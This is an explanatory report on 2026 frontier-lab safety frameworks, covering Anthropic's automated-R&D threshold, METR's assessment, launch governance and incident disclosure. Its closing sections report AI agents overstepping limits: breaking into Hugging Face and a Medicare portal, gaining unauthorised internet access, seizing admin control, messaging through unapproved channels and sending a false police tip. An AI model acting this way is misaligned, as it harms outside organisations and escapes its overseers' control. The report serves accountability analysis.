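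In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR then assessed AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic as of October. Its staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models themselves. They also saw internal surveys and records of training and computing power, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and, at Anthropic's request, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

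METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results people can grade. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the findings, METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most but not all of the team held this view.

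The strongest public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

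Unreleased models made the acceleration easier to see. They include Model 2, which Anthropic had disclosed in August, and its two successors, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz argues that an outsider who saw only the public models could have attributed the acceleration to a single jump when Mythos appeared. The later internal models make a lasting change in the trend look more likely.

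METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that METR's subjective estimate was about 80%. In informal Slack polls, staff rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and they concern individual productivity, which the policy excludes. If people really were 12 times as productive and models were improving only twice as fast, most of the individual gain was not carrying through to model progress.

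METR's baseline also departs from the policy, which calls for comparing Anthropic's recent pace with the fastest extended stretch before AI made a significant contribution. METR instead used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures. The change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and were improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The first one came out in late 2024, in the middle of METR's baseline period.

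Suppose a lab's models gained 10 points a year on average during the baseline period and now gain 19, an acceleration of 1.9. If the fastest three generations within that period gained 12 points a year, the acceleration under the policy's definition would be only about 1.6. Epoch AI's data cover the whole field, so they do not show that this happened at Anthropic. But METR noted that Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase in the same way if it fell in the baseline.

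### Whether Anthropic had crossed its line

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said colleagues had carried out the investigation. After reading their report alongside Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote that the dramatic-acceleration threshold appeared to have already been crossed.

The policy's text gives this reading a good deal of support. METR's central estimate was that the pace of progress had about doubled. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be "plausible", and METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. METR also found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this, so further acceleration looked quite possible. The baseline is the weakest part of the case. Someone who insisted on comparing against the fastest earlier period, or who thought the true figure was nearer 1.3 times, could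 reasonably argue that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

Anthropic first responded on the day METR published. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report on where the company stood in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

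Anthropic gave a fuller answer in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. On 2 November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the prospectus to state that it had met the threshold. Anthropic explained that it based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. On 9 November, it had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

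These statements are compatible, because the system card was about one model and the prospectus was about the company's expected progress. Still, they would have confused outsiders trying to follow the policy. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing also did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when.

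By mid-November, Anthropic and Cotra agreed that the company had met the threshold, though Anthropic relied on a forecast. The earlier disagreement was partly about facts. Nobody knew the rate of progress to within a factor of two, or exactly how much of it was due to AI. Better measurements would have reduced both uncertainties.

The wording seems to have mattered more, though. Anthropic's answer changed from "not yet" in August to "met" in November, while the published estimates stayed close to two. By November the company was relying on the word "expect", which was already in the policy in July. An estimate of just under two could have met the threshold then, if Anthropic expected the pace to keep rising.

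The policy does not specify how far ahead Anthropic should look or how confident it must be. A lab that thought there was a 60% chance of doubling within a year might say it expected to double, while a more cautious lab might wait until the chance was 90%. Even with complete access to Anthropic's data, an auditor could not tell which lab was following the policy correctly.

It is sensible to let safety thresholds depend on forecasts. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research that caused it, so a lab that waited for proof would respond late. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, especially when the company withholds them, as Anthropic did with its forecasts for future models. A threshold based on a forecast would be much easier to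 verify if the lab had to publish the result it expected, the probability it assigned and the time horizon.

OpenAI sets its equivalent threshold differently. Under its April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it acts as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. A lab moving at twice its old pace would fall far short of that second test. One lab could therefore have passed its threshold while another, progressing just as fast, was far from its own, even though "Critical" at OpenAI and "dramatic acceleration" at Anthropic might sound similar to a legislator.

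### What changes when a lab crosses the line

A vague threshold would do less harm if the required response were clear. At Anthropic, reaching the research threshold does not require a halt. The company plans to pursue ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and become better than outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its own safeguards. It also aims for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will report its progress, and at least one outside expert will review the reports.

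Anthropic had already begun some of this, announcing in April that it had launched the security projects. Meeting the threshold therefore seems to have committed the company mainly to work it was already planning. This may be why it could declare the threshold met in a prospectus without changing much else. It told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

The recommendations for the industry are far more demanding. A developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor its own insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Because AI systems might by then be doing much of the safety research, the developer should also consider whether they had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic commits to delaying its models until it meets such standards only in certain circumstances,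 such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. It is hard to see how Anthropic would get that evidence when several labs are close in capability and keep their best models secret.

Some of these duties also depend on a term that does not quite fit the threshold's definition. The rule on outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, for instance, applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. A model that could replace the research staff would clearly qualify, but a dramatic acceleration describes a company's progress over time and may not be due to any single model. Anthropic has now met the threshold but does not think its newest public model has. On a narrow reading, a report could cover Mythos 5.2 without covering any highly capable model. The company's separate promise of outside review probably closes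 this gap for the reports, but a lawyer enforcing the policy under SB 53 would want the wording to be explicit.

### Two attempts to grade the labs

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

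Almost every company did badly on the same things. Most did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, as a nuclear regulator does when it limits the yearly chance of a reactor core melting. They also did not specify which abilities would make them pause development, and had no systematic way to look for unforeseen dangers. These findings are consistent with METR's count, in which eight of twelve policies contained conditions for halting development, because a policy can mention halting without making clear what ability would trigger it.

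A score of 35% reflects the criteria the scorers chose and the weight they gave each one, not the share of the danger a lab has dealt with. It may also be unfair to expect numerical risk limits in a field with almost no record of past disasters from which to calculate them. Because the scorers graded documents, a lab could raise its score by adding a detailed promise and then ignore it, while a careful lab with a short policy would do poorly. The scores also date quickly, since Anthropic replaced its scored policy two months later.

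The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies more broadly, including their safety research, governance and what they tell the public. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems smarter than people.

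The institute also campaigns. It organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it promoted a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The experts assign the grades, but the institute chooses the experts and the questions, which is a reason to look at the evidence for each grade rather than rely on the overall letter. The ranking is more credible than the letters, because Stelling and colleagues, using a different method, also found that even the best companies had much to improve.

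### Whether precise thresholds have failed

The companies' best defence is that exact rules written early turned out to be wrong. This has happened several times at Anthropic. For example, its first policy, in 2023, tied stronger safeguards to a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. By October 2024, the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing.

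The 2023 policy also called for tests with enough safety margin to catch a danger before a model trained with six times as much effective compute could reach it. Anthropic found that it couldn't predict models' abilities well enough to set such a margin with confidence. A rule requiring tests every three months led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. The company once finished its tests three days late and had to report this as a failure to follow its policy, although it thought the extra time had improved the tests.

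Another argument is that precise rules give a false impression of firmness. Holden Karnofsky (2026), giving his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends Anthropic's move away from hard commitments and points out that the company had always been able to revise them. Under the policy that Anthropic replaced in February, reaching a threshold could have required the company to stop training, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A badly placed threshold could therefore have stopped training unnecessarily.

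The examples make a persuasive case against particular rules, but they don't show that vaguer thresholds work better. Some early thresholds were in the wrong place or relied on predictions nobody could make. Halting a useful model because of a test that measured the wrong thing would have been silly, and a lab that has to defend an arbitrary number will come to resent the whole process. But Anthropic discovered that its old rules were wrong partly because they were specific enough for it to tell when they failed.

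The acceleration threshold was also easier to challenge because it included a number. Readers could object to the February wording because it contained a claim about two years of progress in one, and METR could object to "less than 2" because Anthropic's private figures came to 1.97. If the policy had referred only to "substantially faster" research, Anthropic could have given the same reassurance in August, and METR would have had much less to object to. Most of the problems came from the undefined parts around the number, such as "expect", "plausible" and the choice of baseline.

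A lab could also use precise thresholds to trigger mild consequences and leave severe ones to broader judgement. For example, a framework could require an outside review whenever a named index rose for six months at 1.5 times its rate in a fixed earlier period or faster. METR's main estimate of 1.9 would have triggered that review, and even the bottom of its confidence interval would have reached 1.5. A false alarm would have taken some staff time. The lab could then decide whether to halt training on broader grounds, informed by the review. Anthropic comes close to this idea in its policy, saying that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences.

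A lab that chose its own index could pick one on which its models already scored near the maximum, so progress would appear to slow. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since Anthropic's most concrete tests have stopped registering improvements. The index would need regular replacement, and someone other than the lab would have to approve the new one. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

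## Who approves a launch and whether labs have kept their rules

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the people who approve a new model work for the company that built it. Anthropic rewrote its rules, and OpenAI began rewriting its own, as their models neared the most demanding thresholds. The descriptions below draw on Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and accounts of Google's process from Google (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2025).

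| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who advises** | Experts who draft the risk report and colleagues who criticise it | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | Teams that must show they have identified and reduced the risks |
| **Who approves a release** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | The Launch Review forum |
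| **Who approves internal use** | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for "relevant" decisions | The chief executive or a delegate, after a safety review | A safety case review, for large-scale use above certain thresholds |
| **Who can overrule them** | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Little public detail |
| **Who learns of the decision** | The board and the Trust, afterwards | The committee, which can demand reports; staff can request a summary | Little public detail |

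### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may do as a result. The directors and trustees normally learn of the decision only afterwards, when they receive the report and the internal criticism of it.

The exception is when Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models would pose similar dangers anyway. The board and the Trust must then both approve the report. This requirement applies only if that argument played a "major role", and the policy leaves its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two executives who need the approval. The officer could therefore decide that the argument didn't play a major role and that the executives don't need approval.

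Anthropic gave the Trust more powers on 29 April 2026. The Trust can now require an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval. The Trust also receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. These powers help keep the trustees informed but don't let them stop a launch. Outside reviews also tend to come late. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days, by which time the executives have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board and Trust see the report.

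The trustees have appointed a majority of the directors and have the best claim to independence from management, although their terms are short and shareholders can override them. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out the policy, interprets it, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. These duties can conflict, and Anthropic deals with the most obvious conflict by requiring that a complaint about the officer also reach a board member.

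The policy has no separate procedure for approving internal use. Staff may start using a model well before the next risk report, in which Anthropic must explain how it decided to allow this and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. It could make the determination long after staff first used the model.

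### OpenAI's advisers and Google's launch forum

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends a launch, more tests or stronger protection. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI's framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". That is sensible in an emergency, but the chief executive can also choose the advisers and then ignore their advice.

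The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the chief executive's decision, a stronger power than Anthropic's policy gives its board or Trust in ordinary cases. But the committee does not have to approve a launch beforehand, so it has to notice a bad decision in time. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the committee by then. The advisory group consists of OpenAI staff, and the framework did not name them.

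In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Three months earlier, OpenAI's legal filing had listed the head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its rules.

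OpenAI still had the advisory group and the board committee in November, when it described its process in three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. However, OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may" go to the advisory group and come under the committee's oversight. The 2025 framework was firmer, because it had the advisory group review any agent that substantially advanced the frontier, even one for internal use only.

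Google has published less about who decides. Its Launch Review forum approves model releases, and since September 2025 DeepMind has required a safety case review before large-scale internal use of models that reach certain thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026, but an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section thin and found that the framework still relied on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

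### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

The promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover cases where any developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI, a research organisation, notes that this wording was in a footnote. Anthropic's summaries of the policy didn't mention it.

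Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but kept the right to weaken them if its rivals were careless. It now promises more modest safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Its more ambitious standards became recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic has retained some commitments to delay its models. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will hold back its own models until it can do the same. If only one rival adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay its models. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

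Anthropic also dropped a requirement that it was close to triggering. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said it was becoming difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold and the requirement attached to it. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public still had some of the analysis.

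The change mattered sooner than Anthropic might have expected. In November, the company announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, a successor to the highest research threshold in the old policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that level. He saw no plausible way to achieve this within two years except by pausing, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Under the old rules, Anthropic might have had to stop, publicly invoke its exception or rewrite the policy under much greater pressure.

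### Karnofsky's defence and the critics' reply

Karnofsky argues that a rule a company cannot meet distorts its judgement. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant stopping for years, staff would be under pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, such as Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. That defence needed work from teams across the company with different priorities, and he believes it would have been weaker without the policy.

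Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger biological safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that had stopped training at that point would have had little evidence to show governments or rivals. Karnofsky thinks it would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist" while its competitors found it easier to raise money and hire.

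Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe it had made a firmer promise. One recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to break it. Another said people had made career decisions because of the policy. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to delete the commitment that gave the safeguards force. Critics also worried that if the lab best known for caution no longer promises to show that its models are safe, other labs will find it easier to promise nothing.

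Karnofsky answered that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Critics pointed out that he has a stake in Anthropic's success, as an employee and by marriage. This stake is a reason to examine his argument carefully, though the problem of competition he describes is real.

GovAI's researchers initially opposed the change but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, especially on internal models. Still, they concluded that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that the company had failed to correct the impression that the old promise was binding. They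 suggested easy ways to restore some accountability, such as requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys a model above a certain level of ability.

Karnofsky makes a good case against promising to meet standards that may be impossible. But Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as withdrawing a model if its existing biological safeguards stopped working. It already had those safeguards and could afford them. GovAI notes that the new policy leaves it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its own modest commitments. In April, Anthropic added that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, which was already true.

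One critic pointed out that the EU's Code of Practice contains something close to the old promise. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable, though the EU's AI Office can question that determination. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, so breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not by itself violate California's SB 53.

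### What OpenAI may do if a rival goes first

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it may lower its requirements for a type of danger if another company releases a system at the "High" or "Critical" level for that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

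Suppose a rival releases a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, with no filter on dangerous questions. A strict filter on OpenAI's model would then do less good, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. It would still block some questions from legitimate biologists, so relaxing it a little might be reasonable. But OpenAI's minimum standard would then depend on the least careful company with a capable model, and a second lab with the same clause could lower its standard in response to OpenAI.

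Requiring OpenAI to announce the change is the best protection against this, but the company may not always need to use the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's release could therefore lower the standard in a routine review, without an announcement. Anthropic's nearest equivalent requires approval from its board and Trust, while OpenAI's clause does not mention a board vote.

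OpenAI did not include the clause in its May 2026 legal filing, though it promised there to keep risk at "acceptable" levels, which could allow a similar argument. The clause may not last, because in August OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Where the labs' conduct and their rules diverged

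Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, is unusually good evidence because the company confirmed the lapses itself. Besides finishing one round of tests three days late, it reported three others:

| The rule | What Anthropic did | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test autonomy using specified placeholder tasks | Used different tasks without first changing the policy | The rule was ambiguous and the new tasks were better |
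| Test models thoroughly enough to bring out their abilities | Left out some basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts | The risk of badly underestimating a model was low |
| Leave a margin for a sixfold increase in effective compute | Did not design the tests in one area to establish the margin | Nobody could predict abilities that precisely, so it used rough estimates |

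Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and nothing suggests otherwise. For three of them, it changed or clarified the rule to fit what it had done. The changes may well have been improvements, but a company that both reports its own breach and rewrites the rule judges itself leniently. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the lapses.

Anthropic sometimes changed a rule before it could break it. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, it narrowed a security standard that it activated later that month. The threats covered by the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the amendment excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called the amendment minor and argued that few employees could steal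 a model, so the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters. The policy allowed amendments, so this was not a breach, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before it took effect.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI kept its rules with Astra. Under its 2025 framework, if a model reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the company was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra might have done so, and it was still rewriting the framework later that month.

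OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, but continued some training and testing that did. OpenAI said the assessment was preliminary and that it had not classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That fits poorly with its May filing, in which OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

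OpenAI could reply that the new requirements were the missing safeguards, so work that met them could continue. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard before resuming work. An outsider could reasonably defend either reading. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra as a Critical model.

### Models and training runs the labs held back

OpenAI has also delayed its own work for safety. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays. Extra monitoring increased the computing needed to run the models it covered by an estimated 20%. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert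 was false, they had to pause the suspicious activity. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams could not proceed until they met the requirements, however long that took.

The new controls partly failed. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network configuration and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. By 18 November, it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

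These delays suggest that labs don't always put speed first. But the August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face as well as the early results on Astra, and the September stop came after a model had escaped its restrictions. These two cases show that OpenAI will stop after a serious failure. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a test result alone, although the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example.

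Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners and kept Model 2 inside the company. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. If they are right, the labs have good reason to withhold those models. Staff can still use a model withheld from customers, as with Model 2, and this can help a lab commercially by giving its researchers a tool that rivals cannot buy or copy. Without the test results and the internal recommendation, outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced a decision.

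### What an outsider could check

Anyone can check how Anthropic's written rules have changed, because the company publishes old versions of its policy, usually with the changes marked, and a changelog that explains them. These documents show that Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 and removed a threshold in February 2026.

The decisions are much harder to check. OpenAI documents its advisory group's conclusions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. The company publishes its reasoning for a major launch but doesn't promise to reveal whether the group objected or the chief executive overruled it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether the decisions were sound, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to publish their findings.

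Outsiders also have difficulty confirming a pause, because the public can't tell an idle computing cluster from a busy one. An auditor with access to computing records could see whether a training run stopped, when it resumed and whether other work took its place. Decision records would show who asked for the pause.

Labs could disclose some of this without waiting for an audit law. For each major model, a lab could publish the date staff first used it, what the safety advisers recommended and whether executives followed the advice. This would not help anyone steal or copy the model, and it would let outsiders see how often advisers object and how often executives accept their objections.

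## How safety failures came to light

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' computer systems during the labs' tests. California's SB 53 probably did not require the labs to report these break-ins, so they are a good test of whether outsiders learn about serious failures that labs don't have to report. Outsiders did learn about them, but often months later, and in three of OpenAI's best-known cases someone other than OpenAI disclosed the incident first.

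### Who knew, and when

The fullest records concern OpenAI. The company published a long account of its own failure, *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about a second case, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline. Dashes in the table mark missing dates.

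| Case | When the lab knew | When the affected party learned | When the government learned | Who told the public, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Saw suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July; linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face caught the attack itself; OpenAI told it who was responsible on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were; OpenAI on 21 July |
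| **OpenAI:** an agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email from OpenAI | The prime minister's office, nine days after the email | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, 24 September |
| **OpenAI:** agents wrote to outside websites, including a wiki | — | — | — | Outside researchers, 4 September; OpenAI, 5 September |
| **OpenAI:** six cases of misbehaviour, mostly in development and testing | Five of them between 25 May and 9 August | — | — | OpenAI, 16 September |
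| **OpenAI:** four cases involving financial, medical and government data | Months after the events | — | — | OpenAI, 16 October |
| **Anthropic:** models entered outside systems in four cases during hacking tests | The first three by 30 July | — | — | Anthropic, 30 July to 9 September |
| **Anthropic:** a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July | — | About two months later | The police were the affected party | Anthropic, 9 October |
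| **Meta:** a model entered another company's systems during a test | — | — | — | Press reports in August, which Meta confirmed |
| **Google:** Gemini entered three companies' systems | — | — | — | Press reports in September, which Google confirmed |

Anthropic came forward nine days after OpenAI. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. It later disclosed a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. UK government testers reported a separate case.

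On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One of the actions was submitting a false tip to police about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026).

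The timing of these disclosures suggests that labs found many of the failures only because they started looking. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, OpenAI might have started that review much later, and Australia might still not know about the breach.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

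On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time why the agents' messages mattered. Nobody outside the company could have warned them, because OpenAI had published nothing about the episodes in May and June.

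A reporting duty might have helped, but only with a short deadline and a broad definition of what labs must report, such as any agent that seizes control of a system without permission, even inside the lab. With that definition and the 48-hour deadline that Governor Newsom's panel later proposed, OpenAI would have had to report by 7 July, the day it resumed testing. SB 53's usual 15-day deadline would have let it wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

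People also disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its own security team had found the activity. California says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Martin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* that Hugging Face told OpenAI "weeks later".

A day-by-day account reconciles most of these differences. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI found the breach of its own network.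 The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were the same.

OpenAI detected the trouble inside its own network, but it needed its victim's help to learn where the agents had gone. It took a week from the end of the attack, so "weeks later" is an exaggeration.

OpenAI's first announcement was also incomplete. A week later, it added that its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident. Other AI executives had been demanding more detail, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI then published far more than any law seems to have required, including the ignored alert in June. It also arranged for the nonprofits METR and Redwood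 Research to examine the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

### The Medicare portal and the wiki

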